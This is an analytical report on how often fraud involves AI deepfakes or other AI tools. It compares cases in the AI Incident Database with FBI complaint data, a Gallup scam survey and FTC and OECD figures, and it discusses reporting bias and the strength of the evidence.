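Maurine Meleck, an 82-year-old in Ponte Vedra, Florida, was saving for a grandson with autism. In October 2025 she found a Facebook page that appeared to belong to a doctor she admired, who was well known among families affected by autism. She told Action News Jax that the impostor warned her of a coming stock market crash and offered her an investment. She lost nearly $200,000 within a few months.

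By Meleck's account, the deepfake mattered more in this case than in most. She remembered both the voice and the picture as the doctor's. The choice of person probably mattered as much as the quality of the imitation. A doctor has no special authority on share prices, but Meleck had reason to think this one cared about children like her grandson.

The imitation may not have needed to be very good. News4JAX (2025) reports that Meleck is blind in one eye and wrote on her fundraising page that she would probably have missed any flaws. Atherton, an editor of the database, similarly remarked that synthetic media need only be "plausible enough, for long enough" to get someone to act.

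Investment fraudsters commonly warn of a crash and then offer a safe place for the money. Meleck lived alone and told Action News Jax that she had nobody to ask whether the offer was good. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1314* (2025) states that the impersonation allegedly gave the fraudsters access to her banking information, but Meleck wrote that she had handed the money over herself.

The evidence that AI was used comes from Meleck, who called the video "a complete fake". The database entry relies on one news report, First Coast News' *'Just heartless'* (2025), and does not name the doctor. In the Swedish case, Mellqvist could confirm that the advertisements were not his, but nobody in this entry gives a similar confirmation. The entry also has conflicting incident dates, with 1 October 2025 in the editors' note and 2 December in the date field.

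### Live meetings with false executives

All the videos in the cases above could have been recorded in advance. Frauds against companies sometimes use live deepfakes instead, because the target expects to be able to ask questions. In the failed attempt on the bank DNB (Incident 1246), fraudsters posing as the chief executive and chief financial officer in a live meeting allegedly pressed for a transfer of several million dollars. Atherton takes the attempt as a sign that live deepfakes of several people at once are now practical. The case shows that criminals can stage such a meeting, but not that the method works reliably.

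A British engineering company lost $25 million after fraudsters used synthetic voices on a video call, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). In a fraud like this, the deepfake imitates someone with the authority to approve a payment, and an employee then makes the transfer through the company's normal channels. The fraudsters don't need a long courtship or an invented prize, because making large payments on a manager's instruction is part of the employee's job.

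### AI fraud without a deepfake

Some AI frauds don't obviously involve a deepfake. Incident 1275, which the AIID dates to 17 November 2025, concerns a phishing campaign that allegedly impersonated Australian government services in a large-scale welfare scam. Phishing means sending messages that imitate a trusted sender to obtain passwords, personal details or money. The entry's title calls the campaign "purportedly AI-enhanced" and mentions no false voice, face or video.

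AI could help with a campaign like this by writing fluent messages, adapting them to different recipients or copying official websites. The title does not specify which of these the fraudsters did, if any. A phishing attack is also much simpler from the victim's side than the other frauds. A message appears to come from an office the recipient already deals with and links to a page that asks for details. The recipient trusts the office, as victims of the other frauds trust a celebrity or a daughter, so the fraudsters don't need to imitate a face.

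How Cybernews classified Incident 1275 is unknown. If Cybernews counted it as fraud, it probably belongs among the 25 frauds without a deepfake. But if the campaign used generated logos or documents, Cybernews could have interpreted "fake images" broadly and put it in the deepfake group.

Evidence of AI is especially hard to find in text. A victim can describe a voice or save a video, and may notice something wrong with it, but a competent email looks much the same whether a person or a language model wrote it. Establishing which one wrote it usually requires access to the fraudsters' accounts or tools, which victims never have.

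### How organised are the fraudsters?

In the roundup for November 2025 to January 2026, Atherton calls deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model" and describes deepfakes as the front end of an industrial system. A public figure appears to endorse a product, social networks carry the endorsement to a large audience, and those who respond go through a series of steps that ends with them sending money. Individual cases can suggest a lone criminal with clever software, but the database's editors think this picture is wrong.

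On this view, the fake video costs little to make and is easy to replace. The fraudsters can produce many versions, see which ones attract clicks and messages, and adjust the next batch, much as a legitimate advertiser would. Platforms' ad-targeting systems then help them find suitable people. Talking to the victims and moving the money afterwards costs more.

In the preceding roundup, Atherton argues that the method works because people recognise a familiar face at once but need time to check whether it is genuine. The Hendricks and Meleck cases fit this explanation. So does the case of Brightwell, who had only a voice to go on and believed she had to act immediately.

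Several details in the cases suggest organised work. The Brightwell fraud required at least a caller, a fake lawyer and a driver, although the driver may not have known what was in the box. Jane dealt with many characters, though one person could have written for several of them.

Scammers can put considerable work into a fraud. The Australian Federal Police say that scammers sometimes communicate with a victim for hours each day, and that one victim of an investment fraud gave Tasmania Police 5,000 screenshots of these communications. The scammers may also return after the investment has failed and offer to recover the lost money for a fee. Australia's financial regulator took down 12,000 investment scam websites in 2025, which gives some idea of how much material these schemes use.

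The call centre in Tbilisi (Incident 962) is the clearest example of fraud run as a business. Surfshark and the coverage collected in the OECD's *Georgia-Based AI Deepfake Scam Defrauds €33 Million* (2025) both describe deepfakes that drew people into the scheme, and the OECD coverage adds that the fraudsters used invented news reports. So the operation probably belongs among the deepfake frauds, despite its AIID title. It also closely matches Atherton's description, since it used fake celebrities to attract victims and paid staff to persuade them.

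Police have reached similar conclusions. Bitdefender reports that INTERPOL's Secretary General, Valdecy Urquiza, attributes "the industrialization of fraud" to AI, cheap digital tools and cooperation between criminals. York similarly believes that organised criminals defrauded the Cambridgeshire widow, although the police had not traced anyone.

The editors' view is persuasive for the mass advertising, because the repetition across countries is hard to explain otherwise. It is less well supported for frauds against individuals. Many similar cases could come from one large operation or from hundreds of small groups that copy each other and use the same tools, and news reports rarely include enough detail to tell which. In the $250,000 Musk case, police arrested a single man in Florida. He may have had accomplices, but a patient person with a Facebook account could probably have carried out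 that fraud alone.

Fraudsters who use a deepfake, whether organised or not, still have to arrange a payment and keep the victim from asking for advice. "Even if it's a deepfake AI, they've got to still scam you," a security expert named Grimes told Tampa Bay 28.

This is also why people who know nothing about deepfakes can interrupt a fraud. In April 2026, estate agents in Cambridge became suspicious when a woman wanted to sell her home and move to the United States to marry the actor Jay Harrington. They alerted the police, who intervened, as McGachy (2026) reported in *Cambridgeshire Police stop scam victim selling home to 'marry' actor*. The agents did not need to examine a video or a message because the planned sale was enough to worry them.

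### A study of 167 cases

The victims in all five individual forms are private people, but this was not always the usual pattern. *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026), a journal article, examines 167 documented cases of AI and deepfake fraud from around the world between 2019 and 2025. Among these cases, fraud rose sharply after 2022, when generative AI tools became available to the public, and victims shifted from companies towards individuals. Losses shifted more slowly, falling mostly on companies at first and only later increasingly on individuals.

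The delay makes sense because a few corporate frauds can account for most of the money lost long after most victims are private people. The engineering company's $25 million loss equals more than 550 losses the size of Hendricks's. Individuals' losses can catch up when there are enough of them, as in the Swedish case, where 5,000 moderate losses came to twice as much as the engineering company lost.

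The study uses routine activities theory, which comes from criminology, to interpret its results on online crime. The theory holds that a crime is more likely when a motivated offender finds a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. A guardian can be anyone or anything that hinders the crime, such as a relative, a bank's checks or a regulator. The theory fits the cases fairly well. Meleck had nobody to ask and Jane's fraudsters told her to keep quiet, but a family friend's call stopped Brightwell from making the second payment.

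The article also reports large differences between countries and cites China as evidence that targeted regulation can reduce exposure to AI fraud. This is probably its least secure finding, because a decline in a country's documented cases could mean either that fraud became rarer or that fewer cases reached the public.

The sample size is also a reason for some caution about the other trends. The article has 167 cases for seven years, while Cybernews classed 132 entries as AI fraud in 2025 alone, so the two must have used different sources or criteria. The shift towards individuals is easier to trust than the exact timing of the increase, because it agrees with the AIID's recent entries, in which false investment offers to the public are by far the most common kind of deepfake fraud.

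## Does the record show what happens, or what journalists notice?

The AI Incident Database mostly shows what journalists notice. Deepfake frauds are probably easier to notice than other AI frauds, so the 81% figure likely overstates the share of AI frauds that involve a deepfake. The database also undercounts AI fraud of every kind, because most cases never reach the news. Atherton, one of its editors, acknowledged in April 2025 that news coverage "is not always a clear reflection" of the harms taking place.

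### From a fraud to a database entry

Before a fraud becomes an AIID entry, the victim usually has to notice it, suspect AI and tell someone. A journalist then has to write about it, someone has to submit the article (or an editor has to find it), and the editors have to accept it. Cases drop out at every step. Booth (2026) reports Atherton's view in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that journalists cover only some incidents and that only part of this coverage reaches the database.

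Suppose two frauds cost their victims the same amount. In one, a video on Facebook shows Elon Musk promising high returns on an investment. In the other, a fraudster uses a chatbot to draft an email that appears to come from the victim's bank.

Both victims will probably notice that their money has gone. But the Musk video is public, so people who lost nothing can notice it too. The person impersonated, a fact-checker or an employer may complain. In November 2026, for example, the Medical Chamber of Slovenia warned the public about an altered video of one of its members, a surgeon, promoting a supposed parasite remedy. The AI Incident Database uses that warning as a report for Incident 1819, so no buyer of the remedy had to come forward. The email goes to private inboxes, so few people besides its targets will see it.

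The difference is probably largest at the second step. Once the victim learns that Musk never made the video, AI is the obvious explanation. A well-written email gives no such clue, and the victim has little reason to ask how the fraudster wrote it.

Shame can keep either victim from telling anyone. If both speak up, the Musk story is more attractive to a journalist because it has a famous name and a picture. An analysis on the AI Incident Database site lists readers' interests, political bias and conflicts of interest among the things that could affect which AI incidents get reported. Atherton has observed that the examples in the news tend to involve high-profile names, although fraudsters target small local businesses too. Where the victim lives may also matter. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage of AI risks varies between countries and political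 outlooks.

An editor who searches for "deepfake" will easily find the article about Musk, but could miss an article about the email if it doesn't mention AI. Language is another obstacle. In early 2026, Atherton searched Southeastern European sources for missed incidents, and the additions included at least six medical scams from 2024 in Croatia and Bulgaria.

The editors' rules also make the video more likely to be recorded than the bank email. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) excludes an event if the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. A fraudster could have written the email by hand, so it may well fail this test, whereas a convincing video of Musk is hard to make without AI. The guide also generally excludes aggregate claims that don't identify particular events, so a security company's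 estimate of how many phishing emails come from chatbots would not normally become an incident. This version of the guide dates from October 2026, after Cybernews made its count, but it builds on earlier rules and practice.

Text-based frauds sometimes pass all six steps, as the student-aid fraud at California's community colleges did (Incident 1038). An estimated 34% of applications to the colleges were fraudulent, according to the AI Incident Database. The case probably reached the news because it affected large public institutions that had reason to investigate.

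Some deepfakes are harder to report on than the Musk video. A cloned voice on an unrecorded phone call leaves nothing to examine, and a company that loses money to a fake executive may keep quiet. The database therefore probably overrepresents public deepfakes of famous people compared with private deepfakes of relatives and managers, and deepfakes compared with text.

### How much could this change the 81%?

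The size of the effect is unknown, but it could be large. Suppose the database captures 10% of deepfake frauds and 1% of other AI frauds. The 107 deepfake frauds that Cybernews counted would then represent 1,070 in total, and the 25 other frauds would represent 2,500. Deepfakes would account for 1,070 of 3,570 AI frauds, or about 30%.

The result depends only on the ratio between the two capture rates, so rates of 20% and 2% would also give 30%. The share for any other ratio can be found by dividing the 107 deepfake incidents by that ratio and leaving the other 25 incidents unchanged.

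| How much likelier a deepfake fraud is to enter the database | True deepfake share that would produce 81% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 90% |
| Equally likely | 81% |
| Twice as likely | 68% |
| Five times as likely | 46% |
| Ten times as likely | 30% |
| Twenty times as likely | 18% |

If deepfake frauds were more than about 4.3 times as likely as other AI frauds to be included in the record, they would make up less than half of all AI frauds. This is not an estimate of the true share, because there is no good measurement of that ratio.

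A tenfold difference is at least plausible, because small advantages multiply from one step to the next. If a deepfake fraud were 1.5 times as likely as another AI fraud to pass each of the six steps, it would be about 11 times as likely to pass all of them. But if it were twice as likely to pass one step and equally likely to pass the others, the true share of deepfakes would be 68%.

The same illustration shows how the database can overstate the deepfake share while understating the number of deepfake frauds. If it captured 10% of them, it would miss 963 of the 1,070 deepfake frauds. TechRound warns that the real scale of AI harm is likely higher than the database suggests, because the database relies on reported cases. That is almost certainly right, but the undercount changes the 81% share only if the database misses some kinds of fraud more often than others.

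### How strong is the evidence that AI was used?

The AIID's editors rely on published accounts. Atherton and McGregor require only one account that supports the essential facts of an event, so a single news story can be enough, even if its only evidence that AI was used is what the victim said.

The guide does set rules for how editors describe uncertain cases. If people dispute whether a video is AI-generated, editors should say whose finding they are reporting. A result from detection software may not be enough for them to state as fact that AI made the material. They should tag a case as voice cloning only if the source explicitly establishes that someone cloned or imitated a particular person's voice.

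The AIID's title for Incident 1824 shows this kind of caution. A Taiwanese news agency reported that prosecutors had indicted 57 people over a "voice-cloning romance scam" with more than 20,000 alleged victims. The title refers instead to "AI voice-changing software," which can make a man sound like a woman without copying any particular woman's voice.

A doubtful case stays in the database even when it is carefully worded, so anyone who counts incidents by type can still count a "purported" deepfake as a deepfake. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents, found doubts about cause, severity and the extent of harm, and described some of this uncertainty as unavoidable.

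A victim's recollection is especially weak evidence when there is no recording, as in the Brightwell case. People who have just lost money may learn about voice cloning from the police, a relative or a reporter, and then remember the call differently. They may also find it less embarrassing to have been fooled by advanced technology than by a stranger with an ordinary voice. A particular victim may still be right, but recollection alone can't establish whether the voice was cloned.

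The evidence is harder to check when the AI tool is unknown. According to Booth, more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Atherton explains that news reports about a scam on Facebook or Instagram implicate Meta, the platform's owner, but do not identify the software the scammers used to make the material. Without a named tool, investigators can't ask its developer to check whether an account there produced the video.

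The proportion of unknown developers may also become hard to track. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to leave out routine "Unknown" tags and to make removing old ones a high priority. The number of these tags could therefore fall even if the evidence about developers has not improved.

#### A record that grades its evidence

By contrast, the website *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 cyberattacks since January 2023 in which attackers reportedly used AI, and grades the strength of the evidence for each one.

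| Grade | Evidence required | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A statement from the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, with support such as a recording or account data | 146 | 51% |
| Strong | A credible security company or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code | 110 | 38% |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand | 33 | 11% |

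The grades separate cases that a simple count would treat alike. The site rates the January 2024 video call that defrauded the British engineering company Arup as confirmed. It rates the DeStefano case of April 2023, a fake kidnapping with a supposedly cloned voice, as only suspected. The Brightwell call would probably be rated suspected too under these definitions. The Musk videos sent to Hendricks could receive a higher grade.

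The site's deepfake cases have weaker evidence than its other cases. For 2023 and 2024 it lists 32 attacks, and 15 of them have names that mention a deepfake, a face swap or a cloned voice. Only 3 of those 15 are confirmed, compared with 12 of the other 17. This is probably because an AI company can check its own records to see what an attacker asked a chatbot to do, but nobody has equivalent records of a phone call to a victim's house.

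These proportions can't be applied directly to Cybernews's 107 deepfake frauds, because the site covers cyberattacks, many of them against organisations with security staff. The evidence for frauds against private people is probably weaker on average. The site also depends on published reports, and 201 of its 289 attacks were each reported by only one independent publisher. Readers can use the grades to judge how much to trust a case, but the record still omits cases that nobody wrote about.

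Weak evidence affects the number of AI frauds more than the 81%. If a doubtful deepfake turns out to be an ordinary phone call, and the fraud used no other AI, the case should be removed from both the 107 deepfake cases and the 132 AI frauds. Removing 53 of the 107, about half, would reduce the number of AI frauds by 40%, from 132 to 79, but the deepfake share would fall only to 68%. The share would fall by less if some of the 25 other frauds also proved not to involve AI.

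### Is AI fraud growing, or only the coverage?

Reported AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth's account of the AIID's figures, and the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. Reports of malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation, grew faster and reached eight times their 2022 level. That figure relies on the automated sorting described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

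The editors have also been adding incidents faster in 2026. The table uses the ranges of incident numbers in Atherton's roundups and, for the last row, the highest number on the database's home page in mid-November.

| Period in which editors added the incidents | Incident numbers | New incidents | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
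| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 | about 60 |

The monthly rate rose by about three-quarters in a year. But it depends on how quickly the editors worked as well as how much harm occurred, and many of the new entries concern old events. At least 11 of the 27 entries grouped under scams and fraud in Atherton's list for May to July 2026 are dated before 2026, including one from 2020.

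At least nine of those 11 are dated 2025, so they add to the year Cybernews had already counted. Judging by their titles, eight of the nine involved a deepfake, so the late additions look much like the frauds Cybernews found. This only weakly supports the 81% as a description of AI fraud, because the late additions passed through the same six steps.

Kosovo shows how much the editors' choices can affect the record. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern the country, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around its election, then worked backwards through local coverage to find earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

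The mix of incidents has changed too. Atherton classed 22 of the 109 incidents added from February to April as scams, and 27 of the 148 added from May to July. Scams made up 19% of the incidents added over the six months, half the 38% that Cybernews found for 2025. This does not show that AI fraud halved, because Atherton places each incident in one group according to its main theme, while Cybernews's types overlap, and because the Kosovo search added many political videos.

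Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. More reporters now cover AI, and they are more likely to ask whether a scam involved it. The same fraud might therefore have been more likely to become an AIID entry in 2025 than in 2022.

#### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is another way to examine media attention. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that studies economic policy. Its monitor uses software to collect news articles from around the world, group those about the same event and label each event. An "incident" has caused harm, and a "hazard" plausibly could.

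According to the monitor's introduction, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both would be true if, for example, reported incidents doubled while AI news tripled, because incidents' share of the news would then fall by a third. This supports Atherton's point that growing coverage explains part of the rise.

It doesn't show that harm has declined, though, because AI news includes product launches, share prices and politics, which can grow for reasons unrelated to fraud. The OECD's note also covers all kinds of incident together, and its wording is identical on versions of the page from September, November and December 2026, so it may describe an older trend. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some have gained a larger share of coverage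 over time, while others have had intermittent attention or declined.

The monitor's total can't show how fast AI fraud is growing. The OECD page listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,565 in early December. The increase of roughly 2,500 in eleven weeks is larger than the AIID's entire collection. Much of this difference comes from what the software accepts. Of 17 entries from the first two days of December, nine were hazards, including a warning from Elon Musk that AI could lead to human extinction.

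Even the "incident" label can cover a general warning. In November, the OECD monitor applied it to a Canadian police notice about deepfake romance scams, although the monitor's summary identifies no particular victim. The AIID's editors would probably want a specific event. But the monitor also recorded the case of a man in Naples who allegedly used AI to forge bank transfers and avoid paying fines. People compiling a record by hand could easily miss a small local fraud like this, with no fake face or voice.

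#### How much of the growth is real?

At least some of the growth in malicious use is probably real. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025 while malicious use continued to rise. If media scrutiny were the only cause, reports of most kinds of harm should have risen together. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Deepfake tools also became better and easier to use over the same period, which gives fraudsters a reason to use them more.

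A weakness of this argument is that journalists may have moved their attention from discrimination to scams. The figures are good evidence that deepfake fraud became much more prominent in the news and reasonable evidence that it became more common, but poor evidence that it became eight times as common.

### What news reports catch that official data miss

A record based on news is still useful because few companies or governments publish anything comparable. McGregor (2026) gives two reasons in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. He founded the AIID, so he has an interest in defending its approach, but both are persuasive.

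The first obstacle is legal liability. Companies that build AI systems are often best placed to explain what went wrong, but a written account of harm could be used against them in court. The second obstacle is political. Governments have long collected data on security flaws, and most companies accept this. Collecting data on harmful products is harder because it could expose powerful companies to lawsuits.

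Existing laws do little to fill this gap. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents to the authorities. A US bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would create a path to federal incident reporting. Developer reports would still miss many deepfake frauds, because the software that makes a fake video may work as intended, and its developer may never learn that someone used the video to steal money.

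News reports can also include details that a table of losses would leave out, such as whom the fraudsters impersonated, where the victim first saw the video and what made the victim pay. They also cover failed attempts, such as the one on the bank DNB, so the database helps people spot new methods early. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a Harvard research centre where McGregor is a fellow, describes the database as capturing "emerging risks and especially significant issues in AI adoption."

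Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, describe recent criticism that reliance on the media limits what people can learn from the AIID about failures in how organisations implement AI. A reporter may learn that a hospital's system made an error without learning which internal decision caused it. This problem is less serious for fraud, because the victim sees much of the method and can describe it.

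Researchers are trying to make better use of incomplete reports by borrowing methods from public health. Booth reports that Simon Mylius, an MIT-affiliated researcher, is working with the AIID and others on a framework based on disease surveillance. Health agencies also have incomplete reports, since many sick people never see a doctor, but they can still follow an outbreak if they understand how the chance of a case being reported changes over time. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) proposes "nowcasting" measures, which estimate the current level of a problem from partial and delayed data.

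The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a chart of the delay between each incident and its first report, and another of the publications that supply the reports. These charts could help researchers correct for slow reporting and heavy reliance on a few outlets, but they don't show how many frauds received no coverage. Estimating that requires a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as a survey that asks a random sample of people whether they have been defrauded.

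## How much fraud involves AI, according to police reports and surveys?

About 2% of the internet crime complaints that Americans made to the FBI in 2025 referred to AI. In a Gallup survey the same year, 12% of the scams that Americans described reportedly included AI or a deepfake. These are shares of internet crime or scams in general, while the 81% is a share of AI fraud alone. Both depend on what victims noticed, so neither measures how often criminals used AI.

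### The FBI's first count of AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* labels 22,364 of those complaints (2.2%) "AI Related", with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the total. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The FBI did not count AI-related losses before 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

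IC3's analysts can give a complaint one crime type, such as investment fraud, and add "descriptors" that record a tool or medium, such as cryptocurrency. The AI descriptor applies if the reported information mentions AI, even without proof that the criminal used it. The descriptor doesn't distinguish deepfakes from chatbots.

This definition can miss fraud that involved AI and include fraud that didn't. If Sharon Brightwell, the Florida mother who heard her daughter's voice on the phone, had complained to IC3 without mentioning a voice clone, her complaint would probably not have received the label. Someone who lost money on a bogus "AI trading platform" would almost certainly mention AI, even if the fraudsters never used any. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has taken action against companies for misleading offers of this kind, which exaggerated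 AI's ability to make their customers money.

Investment fraud leads the AI-related complaints by a wide margin. The percentages in this table follow from the FBI's counts.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
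| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of all AI-related losses, with an average loss of about $145,000 per complaint. According to the FBI, these fraudsters use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim, and to promote "investment clubs" with fake videos and voices of celebrities and executives. The second method closely resembles the Swedish share scheme in the AI Incident Database.

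Family emergency calls cost far less in total. The FBI groups them with romance fraud and puts losses to these "distress" scams at just over $5 million.

Business email compromise has the lowest share in the table, with 135 of 24,768 complaints referring to AI. In this fraud, criminals pose as a manager or supplier, often by email, and get a company to send money to the wrong account. The category includes the fake-executive video calls that have attracted much press attention, but most cases probably involve no deepfake. Many could involve emails written with a chatbot, but the employee who received one would have no reason to mention AI.

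#### AI-related crime and AI fraud

Besides fraud, the AI label covers 763 complaints of harassment or stalking, 95 threats of violence, and cases of hacking and stolen data. The 2.2% is therefore a share of internet crime as a whole, and the share for fraud alone could be quite different.

The FBI's figures allow a check. It counts 452,868 complaints as "cyber-enabled fraud", with losses of $17.697 billion. Sixteen of the crime types add up to exactly those totals. They include every type in the table above, but not harassment, phishing or hacking. In the same sixteen types, 9,983 complaints have the AI label, with losses of $750 million. AI-related complaints therefore make up 2.2% of this fraud by number and 4.2% by value, almost the same as for internet crime as a whole. (The FBI's fraud group does include extortion, which often relies on threats more than deception.)

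However, the breakdown by type covers only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints and leaves out 8,868. This is hard to explain, because the FBI also says that analysts can add a descriptor only after they have selected a crime type. The main table has a similar gap, with types for only about 768,000 of the million complaints. The listed types cover a larger share of the AI-related losses, $799 million of the $893 million.

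#### Does the FBI undercount AI?

The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and concludes that many victims do not realise the extent to which AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the gap would be the same if the other fraudsters had used no AI.

The definition of the label is a better reason to expect an undercount, because an analyst can record AI use only if the victim suspects it and mentions it. Bogus AI investments inflate the count, and they may be common enough to matter. Between 74% and 83% of AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency, depending on which of two tables in the FBI's report is used, and scammers in that market can easily promise an "AI-powered" trading system. On balance, the FBI's figure is probably too low as a measure of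 AI use, because victims could be failing to notice a very large number of uses.

### The Gallup survey

A survey can reach people who never complained to anyone. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 US adults by web and post in January and February 2026. Gallup drew them from a panel it recruits mainly by dialling random telephone numbers, then weighted the answers to match the population.

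Gallup defined a scam as being deceived into losing money. Identity theft, fraudulent card charges and card skimming counted only if someone had personally tricked the victim. Unlike the FBI's range of internet crime, Gallup's definition leaves out harassment and failed attempts but includes scams that took place entirely by post or telephone.

Gallup did the work with the Stop Scams Alliance, which formed a coalition of companies and other organisations to support it. The funders include JPMorganChase, AT&T, Meta, Match Group, the foundation of the American Bankers Association, and the security companies Feedzai and Netcraft. Some of them sell fraud protection, and banks and social networks each have an interest in whether the public blames the other. The funding is not a strong reason to distrust the results, because these interests partly conflict and Gallup published the wording of its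 main questions.

#### How many people, and how much money?

About 6% of adults, or an estimated 15 million people, said they had lost money to a scam in 2025. Another 4% said someone else in their household had.

Gallup estimates the total loss at $68 billion by multiplying the share of adults scammed (5.8%), the adult population (267 million) and the average loss ($4,371). The average is the least reliable of these figures because half of all victims lost $500 or less, so a few very large losses strongly affect it. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Gallup also asked only about the costliest scam in each household, so the true total could be higher if people were scammed more than once.

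#### The 12% figure

Gallup asked whether the scam had included any of several features, including "AI or a deepfake". Victims or members of their households answered yes for 12% of scams. 40% of scams involved a website that collected personal or financial information, and 19% involved an investment opportunity.

The 12% comes from a group of 472 respondents, so about 57 people answered yes. Gallup gives a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points for this group, but that applies to results near 50%. For a result of 12%, the margin is about 3.4 points, which gives a range of roughly 9% to 15%.

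The margin of error covers only sampling error. Gallup also warns that scam victims may find AI difficult to detect, and one of its interviews shows why. A woman in her twenties applied for a freelance job advertised on LinkedIn after checking the company's website and staff profiles, which looked genuine. The fraudsters contacted her by email, moved the conversation to text messages, and interviewed her in writing on Microsoft Teams. Because she never saw or heard the interviewer, she couldn't tell whether it was a person or a chatbot.

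Much scam communication is in writing, where AI is hardest to spot. Text messages, emails and phone calls were each used in 45% of the scams in the survey.

Victims can also blame AI wrongly. A caller may have sounded unusual because of a bad line, and a household member who answered the survey for the victim may have guessed. Even a small rate of such mistakes would noticeably inflate the reported share of AI scams, because most scams in the survey had no reported AI. The table shows the true share of scams involving AI that would produce Gallup's 12% under different assumptions.

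| Victims of AI scams who noticed the AI | Victims of other scams who wrongly reported AI | True share of scams with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 12% |
| All | 5% | 7% |
| Half | None | 24% |
| Half | 5% | 16% |
| A quarter | None | 48% |

No one has measured either rate. The true share is probably above 12%, because AI-written text is easy to produce and hard to recognise, but the survey can't show by how much.

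Gallup's focus on the costliest scam in each household could also make the figure slightly too high if scams with AI tend to cost more, as the FBI's averages suggest. This would affect only households with more than one scam.

#### Who reports a scam?

Victims told somebody about 79% of the scams, most often a bank (55%). They reported 10% to the FTC and 7% to federal law enforcement, with 13% going to at least one of the two. So about seven in eight scams never reached the federal agencies whose totals appear in the news.

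Victims were more likely to report larger losses to the FTC or the federal government. They reported 3% of scams that cost them less than $125, 11% of those that cost $125 to $1,999, and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more.

The FBI found AI in 2.2% of complaints, while Gallup found it in 12% of scams. Low reporting alone can't explain the gap. If victims of AI scams were as likely to complain as other victims, and always mentioned AI, the two shares should be similar, however few victims complained. The larger losses from AI scams should, if anything, make them more common among complaints.

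The most likely explanation is that Gallup asked respondents directly whether the scam had involved AI, whereas the FBI applies its label only when the victim's report refers to AI. Someone who describes a fake celebrity video may not mention AI at all. The two groups of crimes also differ, and Gallup's question may have prompted some guesses, so the gap does not show that the FBI missed four out of five AI frauds.

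### Estimates of the money lost

The FTC runs a second national collection of fraud reports, the Consumer Sentinel Network. In *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to Congress, the agency counted 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025. It breaks these down by type of fraud, payment method and contact method, but not by use of AI. More than a million reports concerned impostors, the type of fraud in which a deepfake would be most useful. But impostors can also use ordinary phone calls or emails, so this figure doesn't establish even a minimum number of deepfakes.

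Adding the FTC and FBI totals would count some complaints twice, because the FBI's IC3 is one of nearly 180 sources that supply reports to the FTC's network.

Both totals are also far below the likely cost of fraud. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The agency estimates that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, compared with just over $12 billion in reported losses.

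#### The $6.3 billion estimate

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group that is suing Meta over scam advertisements, gives the most specific figure for the full cost of AI fraud. In the March edition of *The Scam Economy* (2026), it divides the FBI's reported losses by 14%, the share of financial fraud victims who had reported the crime to the police, according to a 2017 national survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. This multiplies the reported losses by about 7.1.

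In a July update, the Consumer Federation of America applied the multiplier to the new 2025 figures. Reported losses of $20.877 billion became $148.2 billion, and the $893 million in AI-related losses became $6.3 billion.

The estimate provides no new information about AI's share of fraud, because the federation multiplies both totals by the same number. AI accounts for 4.3% of losses before and after the adjustment. The multiplier allows for victims who told nobody, but not for victims who complained without realising that AI was involved.

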